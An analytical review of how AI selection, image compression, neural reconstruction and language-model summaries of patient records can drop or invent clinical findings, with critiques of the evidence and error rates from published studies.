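In capsule endoscopy, the patient swallows a camera that films the bowel. A reader normally watches the whole film, while selection software offers a shorter set of frames. *AI-Assisted Double-Headed Capsule Endoscopy* reports on 242 patients at two British centres who swallowed a double-headed capsule, which gives a fuller view but takes longer to read. Standard reading took 38.1 minutes, and reading with AI took 18.3 minutes. Sensitivity was 96.5% for standard reading and 95.3% with AI, and specificity was 85.3% for standard reading and 96.5% with AI.

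These figures are hard to compare because the researchers seem to have scored the two readings against different sets of positive patients. The confidence intervals are consistent with standard reading detecting 109 of 113 patients with a finding and AI-assisted reading detecting 122 of 128, although both covered the same 242 people. On those counts, standard reading missed four patients and AI-assisted reading missed six, but the difference means little without a common reference standard. The evidence that AI assistance saved time is much clearer.

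Software can also mark suspected lesions without hiding the rest of the film. In *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, a program drew boxes around them in the films of 249 examinations. Readers found 1,532 of 1,550 lesions with the boxes (6.2 per examination) and 1,339 without them (5.4). Since they missed only 18 lesions with the boxes, they lost at most 18 that they would have found unaided, and they gained at least 193. Reading time fell by about a quarter, from 17.9 to 13.7 minutes, compared with a half in the British study. The two studies used different capsules, but a smaller saving would be expected if readers still watch the film.

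The effect of AI on false alarms is unsettled. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging*, a review, quotes a pooled specificity of 53.7% with AI and 99.8% for conventional reading, the opposite of the British result. It also quotes a pooled sensitivity of 92.4% with AI and 86.0% without. The benefit to patients is also uncertain. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Capsule Endoscopy for Obscure Small-Bowel Bleeding* set out to compare outcomes such as time to diagnosis, transfusions and repeat bleeding, and says the effect on patients has not been measured.

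### Excerpts from heart recordings

With portable heart monitors, an algorithm proposes rhythm problems, and technicians usually check them and choose which excerpts of the recording the physician sees. Software that takes over the technicians' work therefore replaces a step that already leaves out part of the recording, instead of adding one.

Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues (2025) tested such a replacement in *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*. They ran the program DeepRhythmAI on recordings of 14,606 American patients from 2016 to 2019, which lasted two weeks on average. Technicians had already analysed these recordings for ordinary care with the help of an older algorithm. Panels made up mainly of cardiologists then judged 5,235 short excerpts without knowing why the researchers had chosen them.

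The study focused on critical arrhythmias, such as a pause of at least 3.5 seconds between heartbeats or at least 30 seconds of atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can lead to a stroke. It counted an arrhythmia as missed only if either the program or the technicians overlooked every episode in the patient's recording while the other caught at least one.

| Critical arrhythmias | DeepRhythmAI | Technicians |
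|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 98.6% | 80.3% |
| Missed diagnoses per 1,000 patients | 3.2 | 44.3 |
| False alarms per 1,000 days of recording | 12 | 5 |

Because of this definition, the program's 3.2 misses per 1,000 patients are all arrhythmias that the technicians had caught. They count as added misses only if the physician would have recognised the arrhythmia in the technicians' excerpt. There were about 47 of these misses in the whole group, compared with almost 650 arrhythmias that only the program caught. The program's seven extra false alarms per 1,000 days amount to about 100 per 1,000 patients, or between two and three for each additional diagnosis. False alarms are a bigger problem for some arrhythmias, such as sustained ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm. When the program reported one, it was wrong 73% of the time, compared with 32% for the technicians.

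The technicians were about eight times as likely as the program to miss a diagnosis in recordings of one or two days, and 18 times as likely in those of eight days or more. Fatigue or weaknesses in the older algorithm could explain the increase, and better software might help technicians close part of the gap. The study did not count arrhythmias that both missed, so its sensitivity figures for both are probably too high. It also tested only the selection of excerpts. A physician with a full clinic may judge them less carefully than a panel of three, and will have more false alarms to deal with. The program's maker, Medicalgorithmics, employed some of the authors.

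### When the reader opens the rest

Readers need a reason to go back to the full slide, film or recording. With the older cytology systems, the screener examines the whole slide when a selected field looks abnormal. This helps the screener to confirm and grade the abnormality, but it does not help a woman whose selected fields all look normal.

In English laboratories, a second member of staff also took a quick look at the whole slide after every negative first reading. In MAVARIC, 232 slides that were negative on the first machine-guided reading ended with an abnormal result, 21 of them high-grade. Kitchener and colleagues attribute these corrections to the quick review. After an ordinary first reading, the figures were 176 and 15, so the check corrected more results when the first reader had worked from selected fields. The quick review took about a minute and a half, roughly as long as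 reading the selected fields. The 8% loss of sensitivity remained even with this check, and a laboratory without it might lose more. At the American laboratory that Murphy and colleagues studied, a cytologist who found nothing in the 22 fields could complete the diagnosis without viewing the rest of the slide.

With a gallery, the whole slide is already on the screen, but an average review of 70 seconds leaves little time to search it. An ordinary reading in MAVARIC took more than five minutes. In capsule endoscopy, if a full reading takes 38 minutes and the average with AI is 18, readers can have gone through at most about half of the films in full at the usual speed, and probably far fewer, because the selected frames take time too.

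Experts are least likely to catch a missed finding when the case is a heart recording. According to Johnson and colleagues, most of the data is analyzed only by the program. Even when technicians select the findings, the person who receives the report may not check the rest of the recording. *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)* describes a screening trial in which technicians at the monitoring company reviewed the algorithm's candidate findings, and the researchers who received the reports did not classify the rhythms again. A physician whose report shows nothing abnormal has little reason to open the recording unless something else doesn't fit, such as a fainting spell at a known time.

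Adding a few random excerpts to the report would hardly help. A single 30-second episode takes up about 1/40,000 of a two-week recording, so a random excerpt would almost never contain it. A clinic would need technicians to analyse a sample of recordings from beginning to end to find out what its software leaves out. Technicians can miss findings too, and in this study they missed about a fifth of the critical arrhythmias.

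## Compressed and reconstructed images

A radiologist who opens a compressed or reconstructed scan has the whole case on the screen, but the pixels may differ from what the scanner recorded. Hospitals compress images to save storage space and send them faster. They use reconstruction programs to get clear images from quicker scans or lower doses of radiation.

### How compression discards detail

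The European Society of Radiology's *Usability of irreversible image compression in radiological imaging* (2011) describes three steps in the two standard methods, JPEG and JPEG 2000. In the first step, which loses almost no information, JPEG divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 fixed patterns, ranging from an even grey to fine checks. A smooth area needs a lot of the coarse patterns and very little of the fine ones.

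The second step, quantisation, rounds the amount of each pattern to one of a limited number of values, and it causes nearly all of the loss. If the program rounds to the nearest multiple of ten, an amount of 37 becomes 40, which is a small error, but an amount of 4 becomes zero, and that pattern disappears from the block. The third step gives the most common values the shortest codes. It loses no information and saves a lot of space because the rounding has left many identical values.

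JPEG 2000 uses wavelets instead of blocks. It repeatedly splits the whole image into a coarser version and the detail needed to restore the finer one, then rounds the detail.

Much of the finest detail in a medical image is random noise, so light compression does little harm and can even make the image easier to read. But a hairline fracture is also fine detail, and the compression program rounds it the same way. *Technical Challenges of Enterprise Imaging* describes the typical result as blurring, with blocks, blotches or bars at higher levels of compression.

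The usual measure of compression is the ratio of the original file size to the compressed size, but it is a poor guide to how much an image has lost. A small breast leaves much of a mammogram empty, and clean background takes up little space in the file. At the same ratio, a small breast may keep more of its detail than a large one. The ratio also depends on which bits the software counts. A CT scanner may record 12 bits for each pixel and store them in 16. Compressing that image to 1.6 bits per pixel is a ratio of 10:1 if the software counts the stored bits, but 7.5:1 if it counts the recorded bits.

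According to the European Society of Radiology, an image compressed to 10:1, opened and compressed again to 20:1 by a different method may look far worse than one compressed directly to 20:1. Such recompression can happen when a hospital moves old scans to a new archive.

### Three standards

Reversible compression is the strictest standard. It skips the rounding used in lossy compression, so opening the file restores every pixel exactly, and software can confirm this for each image. It therefore protects every finding, for any reader and any purpose. But it usually shrinks files only to a half or a third of their original size. Lossy compression at 10:1 produces a file between 2.3 and 3.1 times smaller than the reversible one, so it saves less space over reversible compression than the 10:1 ratio suggests.

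Visually lossless compression may change the pixels as long as viewers cannot see the difference. To test it, researchers show people the original and compressed images side by side or switch between them on one screen. In *Determining optimal medical image compression*, expert viewers could not reliably distinguish JPEG images compressed to about 15:1 or less from the originals. Such a result holds only for similar viewers, images and screen settings. Radiologists often narrow the range of greys on the screen to bring out faint contrasts, which may also reveal compression errors.

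The third standard, diagnostically acceptable compression, allows visible damage if it does not affect a particular diagnostic task. Testing this requires a reader study, and the result applies only to the findings tested. Compression that leaves pneumonia easy to recognise might still hide a small nodule.

Compression may not be diagnostically acceptable even when it is visually lossless, meaning that readers cannot tell the compressed image from the original. The European Society of Radiology points out that researchers have studied this possibility less than the opposite case, in which readers do well despite visible damage. It doubts that visual tests are sensitive enough for difficult tasks that depend on faint contrast or texture. A viewer comparing two whole images could easily overlook a change in a few pixels that would matter to someone searching for one subtle sign.

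### The 1999 debate

By the late 1990s, radiologists were already reading lossy images, but they had little official guidance on when this was safe. Ritenour and Maidment (1999), in *Lossy compression should not be used in certain imaging applications*, debated whether to use them for examinations such as chest X-rays. (The journal noted that debaters do not necessarily hold the positions they argue.)

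Ritenour opposed lossy compression for primary diagnosis, mainly on legal grounds. The only published standard for sending images allowed no "significant loss" of resolution, which he thought too vague to protect a radiologist in court. Research on the subject was at an early stage, so each side in a malpractice case could find credible experts and studies with opposite results. A jury would struggle to understand the reasons for the disagreement, such as studies that were too small. Even deciding when a scanner had produced the "original" image was not simple. Ritenour accepted that a growing number of studies found no significant loss of quality, but he wanted professional bodies to review them and issue recommendations before individual doctors took the risk.

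Maidment argued that hospitals could not manage without lossy compression. A typical X-ray study took up 20 to 100 megabytes, and even a small institution with 10,000 cases a year would soon fill several terabytes. He considered fears that compression would hide disease largely unfounded, because it first removes noise, then blurs the image and only later creates false patterns. He cited evidence that compression could even help readers find lesions in chest X-rays. Scanners already process images before anyone sees them, and radiologists could learn to recognise compression errors if the screen showed the compression ratio.

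Maidment cited a calculation that images compressed to 17.4:1 are as good for detecting lesions as uncompressed ones if they start with a 25% better signal-to-noise ratio. This is less reassuring than he made it sound, because in X-ray imaging that ratio rises with the square root of the dose, so a 25% improvement takes about 56% more radiation. Compression at that level therefore reduces detectability as much as cutting the dose by about a third. The same calculation showed no such loss at 4.5:1. It used a mathematical model of an observer, so it does not show how many lesions radiologists would miss.

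Maidment argued in his rebuttal that compression allowed specialists at university hospitals to read scans from small rural communities, whose patients might otherwise depend on someone less qualified. He asked whether compression or unskilled reading lost more information. This is a good argument for lossy compression where the network is too slow to send full images, but not in a hospital that could send the originals to the same specialist.

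### The Canadian evaluation

Canada later set out to supply the kind of evidence and guidance that Ritenour had found missing. According to HealthManagement (2012), Canada Health Infoway, which promotes electronic health records, examined official statements and the research literature, consulted two lawyers and helped commission a large clinical study. *Pan-Canadian Evaluation of Irreversible Compression Ratios* (Koff, Bak and colleagues, 2008) reported the results. The study covered seven areas of the body and five types of imaging, and tested both diagnostic accuracy and whether readers could see a difference between compressed and original images.

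At low levels of compression, JPEG and JPEG 2000 performed about equally well, and Koff and colleagues considered both suitable for diagnosis. At higher levels, JPEG did better in some cases, mainly in CT scans of the brain. The Canadian Association of Radiologists adopted the study's table of recommended compression ratios for each type of image in its standard. Koff and colleagues also called for more research on thin-slice CT.

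Eight of the study's 42 statistical comparisons showed a significant difference. In a follow-up, *Letter to the Editor Re*, Norman, Bak and Matos considered whether these differences were due to chance. They calculated a 99% probability of at least one false positive, using the formula 1 − (1 − α)<sup>*k*</sup>, where α is the significance level, here 0.05, and *k* is the number of comparisons. For 42 comparisons, the formula gives 88%. The probability of at least one is also the wrong figure to use, because the study found eight. Chance would produce about two on average, and eight or more only about once in 1,000 studies if the comparisons were independent. They were not independent, because sensitivity, specificity and accuracy all came from the same readings, but chance is still not an obvious explanation.

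Norman and colleagues' better argument was that the differences followed no consistent pattern. If compression had caused them, more compression should have done more harm. But in bone and joint X-rays, where sensitivity differed significantly, readers did better on JPEG images compressed at 30:1 than on the originals, and worst on images compressed at 25:1. Over the whole study, the effects of compression on sensitivity ranged from a loss of 1.4% to a gain of 1.7%, with an average close to zero. The study was large enough that it would almost certainly have detected an overall change of 3.5%.

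These averages make a large general loss unlikely, but they combine very different examinations. A loss in one small group, such as faint strokes on brain scans, would hardly change the averages. For CT as a whole, sensitivity was 0.85 with the original images, 0.88 with JPEG and 0.84 with JPEG 2000.

### Thin slices

The CT images in the Canadian study showed slices more than 5 mm thick. Thinner slices can reveal smaller structures, but they are noisier because fewer X-ray photons contribute to each point in the image. A compression program has to use part of the file to store that noise or discard more detail. Earlier studies had found that compression errors were easier to see in thin slices.

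In *Evaluation of Irreversible Compression Ratios for Medical Images Thin Slice CT* (2012), Koff, Bak and colleagues tested whether this affected diagnosis. They chose 280 exams of the chest, body, bones and joints, and brain, with slices up to 3 mm thick. Most had subtle abnormalities that compression might hide. Each of 25 radiologists read 70 exams in their own specialty, ten uncompressed and ten at each of three ratios with each method, without knowing which was which.

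| | Uncompressed | 6:1 | 9:1 | 12:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, JPEG | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Sensitivity, JPEG 2000 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Specificity, JPEG | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Specificity, JPEG 2000 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.80 |

Average sensitivity was 0.70 on the originals, 0.60 with JPEG and 0.62 with JPEG 2000. If compression caused that drop, radiologists missed or misread about one in eight of the abnormalities they would otherwise have got right. On brain scans, sensitivity fell from 0.77 to 0.60 with both methods. The overall difference was not statistically significant, and Koff and colleagues concluded that compression had "no significant effect on accuracy, despite the apparent reduction overall". They recommended both methods for thin slices at the ratios they tested.

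The study is too small to support that conclusion. The published rates for uncompressed images match 136 correct readings out of 193, which came from about 31 abnormal exams, each read by five to seven people. The margin of error for the difference between the originals and JPEG is roughly 8 percentage points if each reading counts separately and 19 if all readings of an exam count as one. The true margin lies between the two, so the results are compatible with a serious loss and perhaps with none.

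The European Society of Radiology had warned about this mistake a year earlier. It advised researchers to decide beforehand how large a loss would matter, recruit enough readers and cases to detect it, and report a confidence interval for the difference. Koff and colleagues instead made a difference harder to detect by lowering the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0007 to account for running 75 tests. This reduces the risk of reporting an effect that isn't real, but missing a real effect is the greater danger in a safety study.

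The results don't show that compression did harm either. Sensitivity was much higher for JPEG images at 12:1 than at 6:1 or 9:1, which is hard to explain if compression was hiding the abnormalities. A more likely reason is that radiologists saw different exams at each level, and some sets were harder. Showing them the same exams in both versions, weeks apart, would have removed that problem.

The radiologists also rated how different each image looked from its original, on a scale from 0 (unacceptable difference) to 5 (no difference). JPEG images scored 4.16 on average and JPEG 2000 images 4.53. Uncompressed images scored 4.68 even though they were identical to the originals, so readers sometimes reported differences that did not exist. The ratings had almost no correlation with how accurately the radiologists read the images.

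### Current guidance

National bodies have set different compression limits based on the evidence. The table shows the highest compression ratios allowed under British, Canadian and German guidance when the European Society of Radiology compared the three in 2011.

| | UK | Canada, JPEG | Canada, JPEG 2000 | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 10:1 | 30:1 | 30:1 | 10:1 |
| Mammogram | 20:1 | 25:1 | 25:1 | 15:1 |
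| CT of the head | 5:1 | 12:1 | 8:1 | 5:1 |
| CT of the chest | 5:1 | 15:1 | 15:1 | 8:1 |
| MRI | 5:1 | 24:1 | 24:1 | 7:1 |

All three countries allowed less compression for CT than for mammograms. But the Canadian limit for MRI was nearly five times the British one, so a scan that met the Canadian standard could far exceed the British limit.

American guidance sets no compression ratios. The American College of Radiology's *ACR–AAPM–SIIM Technical Standard for Electronic Practice of Medical Imaging*, revised in 2022 and amended in 2023, permits lossy compression that does not affect the diagnostic task. It calls for a responsible physician to choose the method and amount of compression and review them periodically, but notes that the effect on readers may be difficult to measure. This would be hard for one hospital to do, given that 25 radiologists reading 280 exams could not settle the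 question for thin slices.

According to the American College of Radiology, the FDA does not allow lossy compression of digital mammograms for storage, transmission or final interpretation, although radiologists may use compressed images from earlier exams for comparison. For other types of image, the FDA requires an on-screen label showing the approximate compression ratio. Manufacturers must also submit measurements of image quality, such as the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which summarises how far the compressed pixels differ from the originals. The European Society of Radiology notes that this measure does not correlate well with diagnostic performance. It averages errors over the whole image, so a scan that has lost a small lesion can still score well.

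### What processing can and cannot add

Many programs are designed to improve an image by removing noise, sharpening it or filling in what the scanner did not measure. According to the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, a program's output cannot contain more information about a patient than the scanner's measurements did, unless the program has another source of information about that patient.

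Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hallucinations in medical devices*, an analysis from the FDA, that no later processing can recover a diagnostic detail that the device failed to measure. If two patients produce exactly the same measurements but only one has a tiny tumour, a program must give both of them the same image. If the program is partly random, the images may differ, but not in a way that depends on the tumour.

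Processing can still help a person use the information in an image, even though it can't add to that information. A radiologist cannot read a scanner's raw measurements, and may overlook a lesion in a noisy image even when the measurements are good enough to reveal it. Removing the noise can make that lesion visible, but it may also smooth away a fainter one, which no later stage can restore from the image alone.

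Some programs also use general knowledge of what images of the body usually look like. Older methods use rules that engineers wrote, such as a preference for smooth surfaces. Newer ones use neural networks, which learn typical patterns from large sets of scans. This knowledge describes people in general, so the program may be wrong about the patient in the scanner. Even a large training set may contain few or no examples of a rare abnormality.

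Reconstruction software can erase a real lesion when the measurements are unclear. For example, if 100 patients have the same unclear measurements and only one has a lesion, a program that produces the most likely image will show healthy tissue for all of them. It is right for 99 patients but removes the only lesion. A program that minimises its average error might instead draw a smudge in all 100 images, too faint for a reader to report.

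The program can also add a lesion that isn't there. If most training patients with a given set of measurements had a lesion, the most likely image for those measurements includes one, even when the patient is healthy. Both errors occur because the program fills gaps in the measurements with what is typical, so faster scans and lower doses increase the risk.

### Errors that look like anatomy

Conventional reconstruction also produces errors, but radiologists can usually recognise them. If a CT scanner measures the body from too few angles, for example, lines appear across the image. A trained reader knows their cause and does not mistake them for disease. If a conventional smoothing filter blurs a lesion too much, the radiologist can turn the filter off.

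Granstedt and colleagues contrast an image of this kind with one from a neural network. The network was used to restore a CT image that had been reduced to a quarter of its original resolution. Its output looked like a normal scan, but it contained two loops of bowel that the patient did not have and false features resembling plaque. These errors became obvious only when the output was compared with an image made from the full set of measurements. Such an image is usually unavailable, because the program is meant to avoid collecting those measurements. This example shows that convincing false anatomy can occur, but not how often it occurs or misleads radiologists.

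Granstedt and colleagues define a hallucination as an error that is plausible to the person or program using the output, whether it is harmless or affects the task. By this definition, the same error can be a hallucination to a junior doctor but an obvious fault to a specialist. A hallucination that is harmless now can also cause harm later. For example, if a scan shows an invented spot that makes no difference today, a doctor comparing scans next year may wrongly conclude that a lesion has shrunk or disappeared.

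A network can mislead radiologists more often than an older method even if it makes fewer errors. Suppose the older method produces ten serious errors in 1,000 scans and radiologists recognise eight of them, while a network produces five and radiologists recognise one. A manufacturer that counted only errors in the images would report an improvement because the total fell by half, even though the number that misled radiologists doubled from two to four.

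Radiologists normally read a grainy image with caution because they know that the measurements were poor and that a small lesion might not show. A neural network can produce a clean image from poor measurements, and Granstedt and colleagues warn that radiologists may then overestimate how much they can learn from the image. A radiologist might confidently report that there is no lesion when the scan could not have shown one.

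Some networks are also unstable, so a small change in the measurements causes a large change in the image. Adding noise to the training images makes a network more stable but less accurate.

The risk is greatest when a program converts one kind of scan into another. Granstedt and colleagues describe a program that converted brain images from one type of MRI to another and added tumours that were absent from the originals. They advise against producing CT images from PET scans. PET shows tissue activity and CT shows tissue structure, so a PET scan does not contain enough information to determine the CT image.

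The best way to test a reconstruction program is to start with complete measurements, discard some of them and reconstruct images from both sets. Readers can then diagnose from each version, and patient follow-up can show which diagnoses were correct. Granstedt and colleagues recommend testing several diagnostic tasks, since a program may make one kind of finding easier to see and another harder. For example, it may make liver tumours clearer but blur a hairline fracture in a nearby rib. The same tests would suit compression software that uses a neural network to restore lost detail, because it could also invent findings.

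### When the next reader is a program

In many hospitals, compressed scans may go next to another program, such as a classifier that decides which ones a radiologist should read. Most limits on compression, however, come from tests with people. *Breaking Barriers in Emerging Biomedical Applications* notes that the Canadian standard explicitly leaves out compression for computer-aided diagnosis and for later processing such as 3D images. The European Society of Radiology reported in 2011 that early results suggested compression may have a significant effect on computer-aided detection. It also advised against lossy compression in clinical trials that depend on measuring size or brightness, because too few studies had examined its effect on such measurements.

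A compression limit that is safe for human readers may not be safe for a classifier. Visually lossless compression removes detail that people cannot see, but a classifier calculates its score from the pixel values. If it was trained on uncompressed scans, it may rely on fine texture that compression has altered. This could raise or lower the score, though a classifier trained on compressed images might not be affected.

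Suppose an AI filter passes 980 of 1,000 cancers when it analyses the original images. Compression shifts its scores slightly, and ten more cancers fall below the cut-off. A reader study of the compression would show no loss, because radiologists recognise those ten cancers equally well in both versions. A test of the filter on original images would show only the usual 20 missed. Neither test would show that the radiologists never receive the other ten. In this way, compression, filtering and expert review can perform worse together than separate tests suggest.

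The hospital can detect this kind of loss without asking a radiologist to read anything. It can run the classifier on both versions of the same scans and count how many cross the cut-off. If compression is the cause, the hospital can run the classifier on the originals and compress them afterwards. The test needs the classifier's actual cut-off, because a small change in score matters only for scans close to it. The hospital should repeat the test after any change to the compression settings or the classifier.

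Using a reconstruction program before a classifier calls for the same check, though false detail is harder to deal with than lost texture. The classifier may mark a false nodule created by the reconstruction and send the scan to the front of the queue. The radiologist may then take the mark as independent confirmation of a plausible nodule, although both come from the same faulty image.

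## Machine-written summaries of records

A patient's record can contain thousands of notes, and a doctor meeting the patient for the first time may have only minutes to read them. Many hospitals now use large language models, programs that learn to write from huge amounts of text, to condense the notes into a short summary. A spokesperson for Epic, which sells patient-record software, said its summaries are used over 16 million times a month, according to the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026).

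Every summary of a record leaves something out, and the omission matters to the patient if the next decision depends on the missing information.

### Omitted, false and misweighted facts

A summary can mislead a doctor by omitting a fact, stating a false one, or giving a true one too much or too little emphasis. The examples in the table are invented.

| Error | Record | Summary | Effect on the decision |
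|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted fact | Severe reaction to penicillin in 2019 | No mention of allergies | The doctor prescribes a penicillin for pneumonia |
| False fact | A doctor discussed a blood thinner but never prescribed it | Patient takes a blood thinner | The doctor withholds a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke |
| True fact, wrong weight | New chest pain at rest was the reason for the last visit | Chest pain comes last, after years of heartburn | The doctor treats heartburn and orders no heart tests |

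If a summary omits a fact that the doctor would have found in the full record, the omission causes an additional missed finding. A false statement in the summary leads to a misread finding. Researchers usually call such a statement a hallucination, the same term they use for invented detail in a reconstructed image. Giving a fact too much or too little emphasis is the hardest error to count because every sentence in the summary may be accurate.

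Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected real examples from ten physicians who tested Epic's summaries. One summary left out that doctors were assessing a patient for a kidney transplant, although this was in a note the software had summarised. Another described a severe narrowing of the aortic valve as moderate, which could lead a doctor to delay treatment.

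Some facts never reach the model because the record is too long for it to process. The version that Kahl and colleagues tested could handle only 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words), including its own output. One physician complained that this limit had restricted a summary to two notes.

### Counting what is missing

To count omissions, reviewers have to start from the full record instead of the summary. They list the facts in the record, mark those that matter to the decision, and check whether each marked fact appears in the summary.

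Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, used a version of this method on notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of primary care consultations. Two doctors checked every sentence of each transcript for clinically relevant content missing from the note, and every sentence of the note against the transcript. Errors counted as major if, left uncorrected, they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

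The least certain step is deciding which facts matter. In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), two clinicians independently labelled the same documents. Their agreement on omissions was 0.85 for hospital stays and 0.72 for consultations, where 1 means they marked exactly the same ones. Which facts matter also depends on the reader. Epic's software gave the model the same instructions in every department, and Kahl and colleagues think this caused some of the omissions, because emergency doctors and primary care doctors need different facts.

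Even a low omission rate can leave many summaries incomplete. Suppose that five facts matter to a decision and each has a 97% chance of appearing in the summary. If omissions are independent, 86% of summaries (0.97<sup>5</sup>) will include all five facts, and about one in seven will lack at least one. With 20 such facts, only 54% of summaries would be complete. For five facts, independence is close to the worst case. The share of complete summaries would be 97% if the facts were always omitted together, and it cannot fall below 85% however the omissions are related.

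Some of these losses would occur even if doctors read the full record. A hurried doctor might find each fact only 90% of the time and would then find all five only 59% of the time, so the summary would be an improvement for that doctor.

Average quality ratings can hide omissions because they combine good summaries with bad ones. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, reviewers gave the model's notes an average of 4.00 out of 5 for completeness, close to the 4.16 they gave physicians' notes. But 12 of the 150 ratings for the model's notes were 2, compared with 3 of the 150 for physicians' notes.

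Ratings also combine completeness with other qualities, so higher-rated summaries can omit important information more often. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, clinicians' summaries scored higher overall than GPT-4's (7.39 vs 7.00 out of 10), but GPT-4's were less likely to omit important information.

Automated scores such as ROUGE and BLEU measure how many words and phrases a summary shares with an expert's summary. If a 200-word summary omits the phrase "allergic to penicillin", its score hardly changes, and omitting three unimportant words could lower it just as much. If the expert's summary also omits the allergy, the score cannot show that it is missing.

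### Reported error rates

In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) built a program that learns from 5,000 past hospital admissions which sentences in the notes a doctor's summary tends to cover. It then lists the sentences that a new summary omitted but probably should have covered. Two clinicians reviewed the program's ten strongest candidates for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table compares the study's results with those of three others. For Bedi and colleagues, it shows results for one of five sets of documents, in which GPT-5 identified the errors.

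| Study | Model and sample | Omissions | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4, 450 notes | 3.45% of transcript sentences, 17% of them major | 1.47% of note sentences, 44% of them major |
| Kahl and colleagues | GPT-4, 147 summaries with physicians' comments | 46 comments | 5 comments |
| Bedi and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, 500 hospital stays | 48.6% of record sentences | 6.1% of summary sentences |
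| Lin and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 hospital stays | 5.6 per summary | Not measured |

The two percentages from Asgari and colleagues are hard to compare because a transcript has far more sentences than a note. The average note had 3.8 omissions and 0.4 false statements. Asgari and colleagues emphasise that false statements were more likely than omissions to be major, but omissions were so much more common that the notes contained 286 major omissions and only 84 major false statements.

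The omission rate also looks very different when researchers count whole summaries. Kahl and colleagues cite an evaluation of 100 emergency department summaries, 47% of which omitted relevant information. Those summaries weren't necessarily worse than the notes with a 3.45% omission rate, since those notes averaged 3.8 omissions each and would usually count as incomplete too.

The instructions given to the model greatly affected how many errors it made. Asgari and colleagues used the same 25 consultations in all 18 of their experiments. In one series, revised instructions reduced major omissions from 61 to zero. The improvement may be smaller on new consultations, because the researchers developed the instructions on these 25. In another experiment, the model first extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from the list. The extra step itself lost information, and the experiment produced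 47 major omissions and 25 major false statements, compared with 24 and four in an experiment without it.

Summaries of long hospital records omit more than summaries of short consultations. In the five sets of documents that Bedi and colleagues used, about 10% of the source sentences were important content that the model left out when the source was less than twice as long as the summary. When the source was seven to 13 times as long, the figure was between 44% and 61%. The highest figure came from discharge records ten times as long as their summaries, which were too short to keep most of the missing sentences word for word. Hospital notes often repeat earlier text, so many of these omissions probably concern the same facts. Heavier condensing leaves out more, but the percentages are a poor measure of danger to patients.

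Lin and colleagues' figure of 5.6 omissions per summary is also uncertain. It may be too low, because the clinicians saw only ten possible omissions for each summary. It may also be too high, because an omission counted even if only one of the two clinicians thought it mattered.

Doctors' own summaries have gaps too. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier work that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. ICT&health's *AI improves cancer report summaries beyond physician level* describes a comparison in which six openly available models summarised 94 lung cancer reports. The models may therefore do no worse than a doctor writing the same summary, though the doctor making the decision might have found more in the full record.

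All the models in the table came out before 2026, and newer ones may omit less. Research on the consequences is scarce. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries, and only one of those studies analysed the risk to patients.

### Decisions made from summaries

The most informative experiment would randomly assign clinicians to receive a summary, the full record, or both, and compare their decisions. There is little evidence of this kind. In the closest experiments, clinicians who had a machine-written summary or answer could also open the record, so the results do not show how well they would do with the machine's text alone.

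Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, asked eight physicians to review the records of eight patients with heart failure. The physicians answered 19 questions about each patient, using either the record alone or the record and a machine-written summary. They got 88.1% of answers right with the record alone and 86.7% when they also had the summary. The average time was 10.3 minutes without the summary and 9.5 with it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

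The physicians completed only about 30 questionnaires in each condition, so the difference in accuracy has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The summary could therefore have led them to get about one more question wrong per patient, or slightly improved their accuracy.

When the physicians had the summary, they answered 69.5% of questions from it alone and turned to the record for the rest. They relied on the summary most for topics such as past heart procedures (83%) and least for reasons to avoid a common class of heart drugs (28%). Their accuracy was 88.0% on questions they answered from the summary and 86.4% on those they answered from the record. The physicians chose which source to use and may have turned to the record for harder questions, so these figures don't fairly compare the two sources.

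A larger trial at Duke University tested Scout, a program that answers questions about a patient's record and links each claim to its source. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (Gao, Balu and colleagues, 2026), 20 doctors, nurses and other staff completed 200 cases, half with Scout and half with the record alone. Cases took an average of 6.0 minutes with Scout, down from 9.7 without it. Senior physicians scored the work from 0 to 10 without knowing which method the participants had used. Completeness was 0.84 points higher with Scout (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.24). Accuracy was 0.20 points higher (interval −0.20 to 0.61), so any loss of accuracy was probably small.

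This is the best evidence that people can work from machine-selected facts without losing completeness. But the researchers asked participants to verify their work, which staff on a busy ward may not do. Gao and colleagues also say errors of omission need more analysis.

Both experiments probably understate the danger of omissions because the researchers told participants what to look for. The Duke staff filled in set forms, and Verma and colleagues' questions concerned heart failure, which their summaries covered in detail. If a summary doesn't answer a question on a form, the gap is obvious and the reader can search the record. In ordinary practice, a doctor who doesn't know that a patient had a bad reaction to an anaesthetic has no particular reason to search the record for it.

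In *The Effect of Information Summarisation and Visualisation Versus Access to More Notes*, Steinsbekk, Emén and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned physicians to three groups and judged the case summaries and care plans they wrote for complex patients. Summarised and visualised information improved the quality of the physicians' work, but access to more notes alone did not. A summary can therefore help even though it leaves facts out, perhaps because physicians overlook so much in a long set of notes.

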